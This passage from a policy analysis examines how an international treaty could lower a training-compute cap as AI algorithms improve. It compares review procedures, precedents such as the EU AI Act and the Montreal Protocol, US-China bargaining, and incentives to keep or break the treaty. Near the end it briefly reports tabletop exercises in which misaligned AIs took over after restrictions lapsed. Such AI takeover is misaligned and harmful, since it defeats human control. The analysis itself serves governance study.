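If talks fail and the old cap returns, B gets a cap of 10^24, which is 2.5 times what it wants. B will therefore accept any cap down to 1.6 × 10^23 but will refuse 10^23. If an urgent cut to 10^23 stayed in force until both states agreed to lift it, A would already have the cap it wanted and no reason to bargain.

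| Cap if the states don't agree | Caps they might settle on |
|---|---|
| 10^24 (the old cap returns) | 1.6 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 |
| 10^23 (the urgent cut stands) | 10^23 |
| 10^22 (the treaty imposes a deeper cut) | 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 |

The last row shows that a cautious state shouldn't always want the strictest default. With a default of 10^22, A also wants a higher cap and needs B's consent to get it, so B can hold out for a cap as high as 4 × 10^23.

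MIRI could move the reversion point by changing one rule, so that an urgent cut lasts until the council lifts it by consensus. But one government could then keep a mistaken cut in force indefinitely. Scher and colleagues want a careful review process partly to guard against this kind of mistake, since overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions on the public for little benefit. Still, an unnecessary cut does less lasting harm than failing to make a necessary one, so the tighter default is probably the safer choice for a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe.

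Other parts of the draft weaken the veto on cuts. Inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, so a government that cannot lower the cap can still block the other's large runs one at a time, though it should expect the same treatment in return. The technical body can also pause a whole class of runs if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, but this too is subject to a veto.

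These powers don't help below 10^22 FLOP, where developers need no approval. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, an unmonitored run could achieve what used to take 10^23 FLOP. New methods are also most likely to appear in unmonitored runs, because monitored runs may use only techniques that the technical body has approved. The Director-General could lower the monitoring threshold to 10^21 FLOP, but either government could reverse that after thirty days. So a veto on lowering the monitoring threshold may do more harm than a veto on lowering the cap.

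### Review powers in existing law

The European Union already has a procedure for updating a compute threshold. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, where member governments sit, objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, an urgent cut ends unless it is approved.

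The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

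By then the threshold reflected technology that was two and a half years old. At g = 3, algorithms would have become about 16 times as efficient, so a threshold meant to cover the same capabilities would have had to fall to 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But Bertuzzi also reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. The Commission has to weigh these aims itself. A treaty could make this easier for the technical body adjusting a cap by stating what the cap should hold constant.

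The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A treaty body with a similar power could stop an unusually efficient run without lowering the cap for everyone. The body would have to act before training finished, whereas the Commission can impose duties on the developer of a model that already exists.

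California has a fixed timetable for reviews but gives the reviewers less power. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A treaty could combine California's deadline with the Commission's power to act by requiring the technical body to publish a new value for the cap every year.

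The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for tightening a treaty limit by vote. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties can then adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, provided they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without a new ratification.

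Governments tightened the CFC timetable this way. They have made their adjustments by consensus, but because a vote is possible, a state that expects to lose one has a good reason to settle. If the parties cannot agree on an adjustment, the existing timetable continues, including any cuts still to come.

A compute treaty could not simply copy the voting rule. Two countries do most of the frontier AI development, and a two-thirds majority of all states could outvote both. If the treaty required both to be in the majority, each would regain a veto. Weighting votes by each country's AI compute would not solve this either, since any country with more than a third of the total could block a two-thirds majority.

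### How long a cut takes

Suppose that on day 0 a developer starts using a method that needs a tenth of the usual compute, so the cap should fall from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. Experts confirm the gain on day 90, which fits the two to three months that detection alone may take. The table shows when the cap would reach 10^23 if everyone then acted as fast as the rules allow.

| Procedure | Day the cap reaches 10^23 | If one leading AI power objects |
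|---|---|---|
| Schedule of threefold yearly cuts | about 765, if other progress stops | no effect |
| Miotti's treaty | next yearly meeting, by day 455 | that state can probably keep 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues | 91 | cap returns to 10^24 on day 121 |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 91 | cut stays if a majority of the council approves |
| Standard-FLOP board, voting within a week | 97 | cut stays |
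| Delegated act on the EU model | 182 to 273 | cut takes effect unless enough other governments or the Parliament also object |
| Adjustment on the Montreal model | 454 to about 819 | cut binds the objector if the vote passes |

The scheduled cuts do not account for the discovery. They offset ordinary progress of threefold a year, so if that progress continues, the largest lawful run stays at ten times the intended effective compute until the parties renegotiate. The cuts would offset the discovery only if other progress stopped, and doing so would then take 2.1 years.

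Under MIRI's two-power draft, the Director-General can cut the cap on day 91. If China or the United States refuses to extend the cut, developers only have to wait thirty days for it to lapse. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General may issue the same order again on day 121. Repeated orders could amount to a permanent cut, but either government could probably stop them with its general veto over the technical body.

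The Montreal procedure is slow because a proposal must reach the parties six months before they meet, and a decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice of it. A proposal that just misses the deadline for one annual meeting waits another year. These delays suited an industry that had to replace its equipment. Compute-treaty negotiators could keep the vote but require only thirty days' notice of a proposal and have the cut take effect at once. The lower cap would then apply by about day 120.

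None of these procedures covers the first ninety days. A developer with 1,000 H100 chips running at full speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days, so it could finish seven such runs before the experts had confirmed anything. Faster voting can't prevent that, so the starting cap still needs a margin for delays in lowering it and for sudden gains in algorithmic efficiency.

### When a review beats a schedule

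Reviews can adjust the cap for both steady progress and sudden discoveries, but only if the parties agree on a new cap often enough. If g is 10 and the negotiators guessed 3, a fixed schedule is 37 times too loose after three years. Suppose the parties instead hold a review every year, using measurements six months old. How much the cap permits after the third review then depends on when they last agreed on a new cap.

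| Last successful review | Effective compute of the largest lawful run, relative to the target |
|---|---|
| Year 3 | 3.2 times |
| Year 2 | 32 times |
| Year 1 | 316 times |
| None | 1,000 times |

The reviews do better than this schedule unless they fail two years in a row. With a veto on the council, that could easily happen, since a government that blocked a cut one year would often have the same reasons the next. But if the negotiators had guessed g correctly, the schedule would beat even a perfect series of reviews, because it has no lag. Negotiators should therefore prefer a review when they are unsure of g but expect to keep cooperating, and a schedule when they have a good estimate of g but expect relations to worsen.

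### Pressure on the experts

The more power a technical body has, the more reason governments and companies have to influence it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General serves a four-year term and can be reappointed once. The council decides by consensus, so neither of its two member governments can dismiss the Director-General alone, but either can block a second term. A Director-General who wants to be reappointed therefore has a reason not to offend either government. The two governments also fund the technical body and approve its budget. In the fifteen-member version, every party contributes funding and dismissal takes a two-thirds vote, which gives each government less leverage. A single, longer term and a budget fixed for several years would reduce that leverage further.

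Companies could gain influence too, because the people best able to judge a new training method may well have worked for the developers that the cap restricts. Under the standard-FLOP proposal, inspectors should have experience of frontier AI but must never have had a conflict of interest with the organisation whose runs they evaluate. There may be few people who meet both conditions.

A small staff would depend more on what companies choose to tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, just before the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models. MIRI's technical body would have to evaluate models and also review the code of monitored runs, maintain the list of approved techniques, track chips and estimate algorithmic progress.

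Estimates of algorithmic progress are easy to politicise because respectable methods give different results. Ho and colleagues obtained central values of g from 2.7 to 20, which would require lowering a cap of 10^24 FLOP to between 3.7 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP after one year. A government that wanted a loose cap could defend the lowest value of g without making up evidence. The parties can reduce this problem by choosing the method before they know its result.

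They could also use the median of several independent estimates. Suppose nine experts estimate that algorithms have become 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 times more efficient, so the median is 10. If a government persuades the experts who said 12, 15 and 20 to say 1 instead, the median falls to 5 and the cap ends up twice as high as it should be. Those three experts can't push the median below 5, however extreme their answers. A government that controlled five of the nine could choose the result.

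A larger difficulty is that the body may not know about the best methods. It can estimate the efficiency of declared runs from test scores, but it can't measure the effect of a method that a developer holds back.

How the technical body shares information affects whether developers will disclose better methods to it. Under the two-power draft, the body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so a company in either country that disclosed a better method would also be disclosing it to the other country's government. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies version, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. Developers might be more open with this agency, but governments would have to accept cuts to the cap based on evidence they couldn't check. For rival governments, being able to check the evidence probably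 matters more than developers' openness, since neither government is likely to give up compute on an outsider's word.

Secret programmes are harder still, because evidence about them would come mainly from national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. If American intelligence learned that a Chinese programme had found a method ten times as efficient, Washington might not want to reveal how it knew. Even if the evidence convinced the Director-General to lower the cap, the cut would lapse after thirty days unless China approved it. A fifteen-member council would avoid this problem, but its other members might have no way to judge the intelligence for themselves.

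### Letting experts speed up a scheduled decline

A treaty can combine a schedule with expert review by making the schedule the reversion point. The cap falls on fixed dates, experts can lower it further, and only a consensus of the governments can stop a cut or raise the cap. If the scheduled cuts divide the cap by h each year, and X is the additional factor by which the experts have lowered it, then

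C(t) = C0 / (h^t × X).

X is never less than 1, so the experts can speed up the decline but not slow it. With h = 3 and a starting cap of 10^24, the cap is at most 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. If g turns out to be 10, the experts can raise X to 37 and lower the cap to the correct value of 10^21. If they can't agree, X stays at 1 and the cap still follows the schedule.

If algorithmic efficiency only doubles each year, the same schedule leaves the cap 3.4 times too low after three years, and the governments have to agree to relax it. Negotiators can make this less likely by choosing an h near the low end of the estimates and relying on the experts to make any further cuts. But with a low h, the schedule offers less protection if the experts come under political control.

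Governments may refuse to give experts unlimited power over the cap. As a compromise, the experts could cut it by up to tenfold in a year on their own, which would cover an efficiency gain as large as the one from the transformer. A deeper cut would need approval from a qualified majority of the council within ninety days. To protect developers from lasting mistakes, each cut by the experts could expire after a year unless they confirmed it with new measurements. If a cut expired, the cap would return to its scheduled value, not to its value before the cut.

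If the United States and China insisted on keeping their vetoes, MIRI's draft could still be improved by letting an urgent cut stand unless one of them vetoed it within thirty days and published its reasons. Neither could then end the cut by staying silent. After a veto, the cap would return to the schedule and keep falling.

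## Whether rival states would agree to a falling cap

Before any of these rules can bind the United States and China, both governments have to sign. In one way, signing is easier if the cap will fall. A fixed cap has to be low enough on the first day to still work on the last, so parties who want to hold effective compute below A for T years have to set it at

C = A / g^T.

Suppose the governments want no new model to exceed 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured against the algorithms available at signing. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year (g = 10), a fixed cap must start at 10^24 FLOP to achieve this for three years. A falling cap can start at 10^27 FLOP, the ban threshold in two of the draft proposals, and reach 10^24 only at the end of the third year. The governments then give up much less when they sign, and leave the deeper cuts to later years and perhaps to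 their successors.

Those later cuts also make a falling cap harder to accept. A government can estimate what it will lose under a fixed cap, because it knows its own chips and methods. Its losses under a falling cap depend on how fast its algorithms improve compared with its rival's, and on who measures the improvement.

### Who gains under each rule

Suppose an efficient state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and a chip-rich state has 400,000, but the efficient state's developers need only a quarter as much compute for the same result. If each state used all its chips at full speed for 100 days, the efficient state would perform 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the chip-rich state 3.4 × 10^27. Measured against the chip-rich state's algorithms, both runs have an effective compute of 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, so the two states are level without a treaty.

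| Rule | Efficient state's best new model (effective FLOP) | Chip-rich state's best new model (effective FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 3.4 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| One cap of 10^24 FLOP for both | 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| One cap of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP for both | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Separate multipliers, effective compute capped at 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

The efficient state wants a single cap because it turns the tie into a fourfold lead. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, that lead is about 0.23 points, or five months of recent progress at the frontier. The chip-rich state wants separate multipliers because they restore the tie and still let it run four times as many copies of an equally good model.

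Lowering a single cap doesn't change the ratio between the two states' effective compute, which depends only on their algorithms, so the objection that a falling cap favors the rival applies equally to a fixed one. But a falling cap does leave the weaker state with less effective compute. Suppose the efficient state's algorithms improve threefold a year and the chip-rich state's only twofold. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, the chip-rich state's best lawful model still grows eightfold in three years, to 8 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. If the parties instead lower the cap to hold the efficient state at 10^24, the chip-rich state's best new model shrinks from 2.5 × 10^23 to 7.4 × 10^22 over the same period. Its government would have to explain at home why discoveries by researchers in another country make its own new models worse every year. It might accept this if it expected to learn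 the rival's methods soon through publications, hiring or spying.

The Montreal Protocol set each country's limit as a percentage of that country's own past use, and a compute cap could do the same. If both states had to cut their largest feasible run a thousandfold, the efficient state could use 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP and the chip-rich state 3.4 × 10^24. The two states would stay level at first, and nobody would need to measure an algorithm. But the rule would reward whichever state built the most capacity before the baseline date.

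The United States may lead in both chips and algorithms. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, and that he wants American laboratories to keep their technological lead. If he is right about both leads, a single cap would leave the United States with the better new models but make most of its lead in chips useless for training. At full speed, 100,000 H100s complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 400,000 complete it in 42 minutes, so having four times as many chips would save only about two hours. If Chinese developers have become more efficient because they are short of chips, a single cap could favor China instead. Neither government can be sure which side has the better algorithms,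 because each side's best methods are secret.

### The leader's old models

Scher and colleagues' proposal would leave existing models in use, so the leading state would start with better models than its rival would be allowed to train. Better algorithms would eventually let the rival match those models legally under a fixed cap, but not under a cap that falls as fast as algorithms improve. The rival might therefore sign a treaty with a fixed cap but refuse the same treaty with a falling one.

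The leading state might not see this as a win. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, along with costs to industry and financial markets. The United States would keep the models it has but could no longer stay ahead by training better ones, and a secret programme elsewhere could overtake it.

The follower's objection is the easier one to meet, because the leader could sell access to its old models or hand over copies of them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that make up a trained system. If so, China would lose less from a freeze than it appears to.

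### Secrets, vetoes and data centres

Negotiators need to know about chips and FLOP to agree on a fixed cap, but to agree on how a cap should fall, they also need to know how good each state's algorithms are. The state with the best algorithms has a strong incentive to conceal this. In the example, if the efficient state admits that it needs only a quarter of the compute, the chip-rich state will demand multipliers or a lower cap. Because the efficient state benefits from concealment under either rule, the chip-rich state will suspect a hidden advantage even where there isn't one.

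Governments are cautious about sharing information far less valuable than training recipes. After the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, the consultant Paul Triolo said its durability would depend on how they protect sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their own plan could leak sensitive information.

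A decline schedule avoids most of this, because the parties can agree on a yearly cut without inspecting each other's code. They could base the cut on published models alone and leave a margin for secret methods. The schedule would be cruder than one based on full disclosure, but rivals would find it much easier to sign.

Rival states may be unwilling to let experts decide later cuts to the cap. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. An international board that could lower the limit for American companies without American consent is close to what he rejected. Governments can keep a veto over cuts, but then any one of them can block a cut and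 leave the cap too high.

Data-centre owners would also lobby against the treaty, mainly because they would lose income when the cap first stopped the largest runs. A fixed cap at the same starting level would cause the same loss. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a centre with 100,000 H100s could complete about 3,100 runs of the maximum size in a year, and few owners would have customers for so many. Most of the centre's chips would have to do something other than training from the first day. Lowering the cap to 10^23 FLOP would then shorten the largest run from under three hours to 17 minutes, but the owner would lose little additional income. A falling cap that starts high postpones the main loss, which gives the industry time to adapt and to fight the later cuts.

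Trump told Fox News after the summit that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

### What could bring them to sign

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks people are too quick to describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. His 2026 essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the risk of human extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and the rival shapes the world order if humanity survives. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But if neither country rushes, the risk is only 10%. Rushing alone would add 40 percentage points, so you may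 well prefer to hold back as long as the rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation can hold only if each player expects the other to cooperate.

Carlsmith adds that real governments may not fit the example. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush no matter what its rival does, and won't want a treaty.

A crude calculation shows how much depends on that belief. Let each government value winning the race at 1, and both losing it and extinction at 0. Racing ends in extinction with probability x. A treaty reduces this to y and divides the benefits of survival between the two. If the governments put their own chances of winning at p1 and p2, there is a division that both prefer to racing only when

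(1 − x) × (p1 + p2) < 1 − y.

Suppose two rival states each think they have a 60% chance of winning an AI race, and value winning at 1 and both defeat and extinction at 0. If the risk of extinction is 50% with racing and 10% under a treaty, their expected values from racing add up to 0.6, while a treaty gives them 0.9 to divide, so both can be much better off. If the risks are 10% and zero, the totals are 1.08 for racing and 1 for a treaty, so no division satisfies both. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt, but in this calculation it is enough only if leaders consider extinction much worse than defeat. If they value extinction at −5, each expects only 0.04 from racing, and almost any treaty is better.

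Both governments may well be this optimistic. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's report that America has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", which suggests he highly values coming first.

The same inequality gives a cautious government a reason to insist on a falling cap. Under a fixed cap, y gradually rises again as algorithms improve, so after a few years the treaty offers little advantage over racing. A government that gives up its chance of winning the race will want more than a short delay in return.

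#### Fear of the other side

A treaty should appeal to governments that fear each other's progress, because it would also restrain their rivals. So far, though, that fear has mostly led them to compete. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous and argues that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

A US-only slowdown is a limited alternative to an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project is more positive about slowing American companies first, because their Chinese competitors would then have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The two views are compatible, because a company that catches up by copying must then make its own discoveries. But slowing down alone would give up the American lead for uncertain gains, and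 an agreement that China also keeps would be worth much more to Washington.

#### Letting people keep using AI

Under Scher and colleagues' plan, companies could go on selling today's AI, so a treaty need not destroy all the value that Trump wants to protect. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of an interdisciplinary research group, goes further and proposes ending production of chips that can train frontier models. Only chips designed to run approved models would be allowed, some with a single model built permanently into the hardware. Chips with a built-in model sell poorly today because models go out of date so fast. A pause would remove that drawback and so create a market for them. The group thinks the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

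This argument gets weaker the longer governments wait. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, a treaty would also have to control how people run AI. Governments could then no longer promise businesses that they may keep what they have.

#### Entering in stages

States could adopt the agreement in stages. An appendix to the draft by Scher and colleagues describes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the complete treaty, which they say is how arms control has usually developed. A falling cap fits this approach well because the parties could begin by reporting their large runs to each other, then set a cap above anything either has trained, and lower it as inspectors gain experience. Neither side would have to stop a training run until it had seen the other comply for a while.

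However, the longer the early stages take, the lower the cap has to start. Barnett warns that governments may stockpile chips if they see a ban coming, and a slow, public approach to a cap would give them time to do so.

#### Paying the reluctant

In the two-state example, compensation could make a rule acceptable to the state that dislikes it. The efficient state could license its better models to the chip-rich state, which has the hardware to run four times as many copies. Both would gain compared with a treaty that left each with only its own models and chips. For countries other than the two leaders, Scher and colleagues suggest offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if these are not enough.

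Washington and Beijing already negotiate over AI and trade at the same meetings. Their September summit produced both the AI dialogue and a framework for $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Chips would be the obvious thing for Washington to offer China in return for accepting a cap, but more training chips in China would make any cap harder to police. Chips that can run only approved models would be safer to offer.

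It is less clear whether the United States should restrict chips now to have something to offer later. Wiblin expects stronger export controls to improve America's position if it ever sought an AI treaty with China. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says he would rather keep chip exports out of the AI talks to create a better atmosphere. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, by restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and that two Chinese ministries objected.

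### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In Washington in September, they added the channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, which say they will use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the same date.

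The agenda is modest compared with a treaty. In November, Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* listed AI safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight of critical decisions as its focus. Triolo points out that the incident channel can't work until both countries require companies to report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A treaty that lowers a compute cap would need a much more demanding reporting system.

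The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but the two sides did not put this in any written statement. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or dates. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These remarks are hard to reconcile with his statement at the summit against global regulation, unless he means rules that don't slow development. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen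 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Xi has said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. This position is compatible with a limit on training but doesn't include one.

The public accounts of these meetings give no sign that either government has discussed a compute cap, let alone a falling one. The accounts are short, and officials may have said more in private. Still, neither government has yet announced what its guardrails will cover, so the two are probably far from negotiating a yearly cut in a FLOP cap.

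### Whether the political will exists

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In their view, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to halt AI development. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger.

Journalists and analysts writing before the September summit expected little. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought cooperation on the most dangerous risks might be possible. The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises against counting them out. After the summit, McGuire said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

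Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". A national government can already order its companies to slow down, but no one has that authority over countries, and he isn't sure that creating it would be desirable. He worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian regimes. He still wants governments to develop the ability to slow AI down in case they need it, and he thinks political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

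American voters already seem to want slower development. In an AP-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development. By Wiblin's count, the November elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Congress cannot negotiate with China on its own. A poll about speed is also weak evidence of whether people would support a treaty that lowers the legal size of training runs every year.

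Some members of Congress want much more than a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The leading laboratories have moved towards pacing but not towards a cap. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with safety thresholds, government power to block unsafe models and perhaps a 60-to-90-day wait before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He said his company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But he still considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian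 states might then build it first.

That objection applies mainly to a pause that China doesn't join, which a verified treaty is supposed to prevent. Amodei also thinks AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, so he would probably oppose a freeze even if both countries kept to it. He might find a chosen pace of progress easier to accept, since models could still improve. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in summer 2026 that is closer to what a treaty needs. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

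## Whether states would keep to a cap that keeps falling

Each government decides again every year whether to stay in the treaty, whatever concessions persuaded it to sign. A falling cap makes staying harder, because the treaty allows smaller and smaller training runs even as the state becomes able to carry out larger ones.

### Possible and permitted training

The ratio of possible to permitted training is the FLOP that the largest data centre could put into one run of a set length, say 100 days, divided by the cap. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the computing speed of the largest AI installations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues and the cap falls threefold a year, the ratio will grow about 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3).

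The figure of 2.5 comes from a world without a cap. A cap would give companies less reason to build huge sites for training, though they might still build them to serve customers. The total stock of AI chips has been growing faster than the largest sites. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, links to an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. If the largest sites grew that fast, the ratio would grow almost tenfold a year. If the cap also fell tenfold a year, the ratio would grow 33-fold a year, or 25-fold if the sites grew only 2.5-fold.

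The table assumes that the largest site has 100,000 H100s running at full speed, and that the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year to match algorithmic progress. The last two columns show how long that site would take to train a model with 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, a thousand times what the treaty allows.

| Years after signing | Ratio, site grows 2.5-fold a year | Ratio, site stops growing | Time to train the forbidden model, site grows | Time, site stops growing |
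|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 850 | 117 days | 117 days |
| 1 | 6,400 | 2,600 | 16 days | 39 days |
| 2 | 48,000 | 7,700 | 2 days | 13 days |
| 3 | 360,000 | 23,000 | 7 hours | 4 days |

If chip production stopped, the constant-site case would roughly apply instead of the growing-site one. The ratio would still triple every year, because better algorithms keep lowering the cap. The largest site could also keep growing for a while without new chips, since MIRI's agreement moves existing ones into fewer buildings. As Barnett describes that regime, chip production continues and governments track new chips into monitored data centres, so the faster columns are closer to what MIRI's draft would produce.

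Capability rises slowly with compute, so a 360,000-fold gap between the compute a state could use and the cap is less tempting than it sounds. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the 850-fold gap on the first day corresponds to about 1.1 points, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the gap grows 7.5-fold a year, three more years add another point. The best model a state could train would then be ahead of the best it is allowed to train by about twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, if a slope measured on twelve models holds over so large a gap.

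### What a state gives up each year

Defenders of a falling cap can reply that it requires no new sacrifice from states, because a cap that falls only enough to offset efficiency gains keeps the permitted level of AI capability the same. A government that accepted that level when it signed can presumably accept it later.

The reply is right about what states have, but their temptation to defect depends on what they could have by defecting. Defecting would be no less rewarding in absolute terms under a fixed cap, because the defector would have the same chips and algorithms and would build the same forbidden model. The ratio grows only 2.5-fold a year under a fixed cap because lawful models improve too, and the falling cap is meant to prevent that improvement. Any treaty that froze capability would have this problem.

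### When restraint pays

Game theorists study such agreements as repeated games, in which players who meet again and again can punish today's cheating tomorrow. Let G be the one-time gain from defecting before the other side responds. Let L be how much better a year of mutual restraint is than a year of the race that would follow. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives next year compared with this one, including its doubts about whether the treaty will survive. If defection is certain to end the treaty, a government does better to comply when

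G < δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL / (1 − δ).

The future of the treaty is worth 4L to a state when δ is 0.8 but only L when δ is 0.5, so at the lower value a much smaller gain is enough to make the state break the treaty.

A falling cap raises G because it widens the gap between possible and permitted models. Suppose G is proportional to that gap on the capability scale and equals 3L at signing, with δ at 0.8. The treaty then stops being worth keeping once G passes 4L. This happens after about thirteen months if the ratio grows 7.5-fold a year, or about two years if the largest site stops growing. The example shows how a treaty that is worth keeping when signed can soon stop being so, but the dates are unreliable because nobody has measured G or L.

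L can also rise or fall. A race that starts with more chips and better algorithms would be faster and harder to control, so a government that fears losing control of AI has more to lose from a breakdown every year. A government that sees mainly the benefits it is missing will put L lower every year, perhaps below zero. The build-up of chips and algorithms therefore strengthens a treaty as long as the governments in it fear losing control. An election can replace a fearful government with a confident one, and among confident governments the same build-up weakens the treaty.

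The infinite sum assumes that nobody knows which year will be the treaty's last, but a cap that keeps falling eventually reaches a level that inspectors can't police. If the parties expect only five more years, the future is worth 2.7L instead of 4L, and with one year left it is worth 0.8L. Each side then has reason to leave before the end, and to leave earlier still if it expects the other to do so. A plan for what happens afterwards would give them a reason to stay.

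If a state cheats secretly, the right-hand side must be multiplied by the chance of being caught, which falls as forbidden runs get smaller. Barnett adds that states which stop trusting the monitoring may demand full access to each other's workloads or, as a last resort, have chips switched off in front of a rival's inspectors. Switching off the chips would end the income from running existing models, which would make restraint worth less to everyone.

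Governments can also abandon a cap openly, without cheating on it first. The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, and in about ten of them the United States and China began by agreeing to attempt something like its Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about a game in which the players restricted the compute used for AI development, without seeing what it was used for, and kept tightening the limit. After a few years they had made little progress on AI safety. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. He thinks this happened roughly twice. The exercises are weak evidence because the people who run them prefer a different design for an agreement.

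### Discoveries worth hiding

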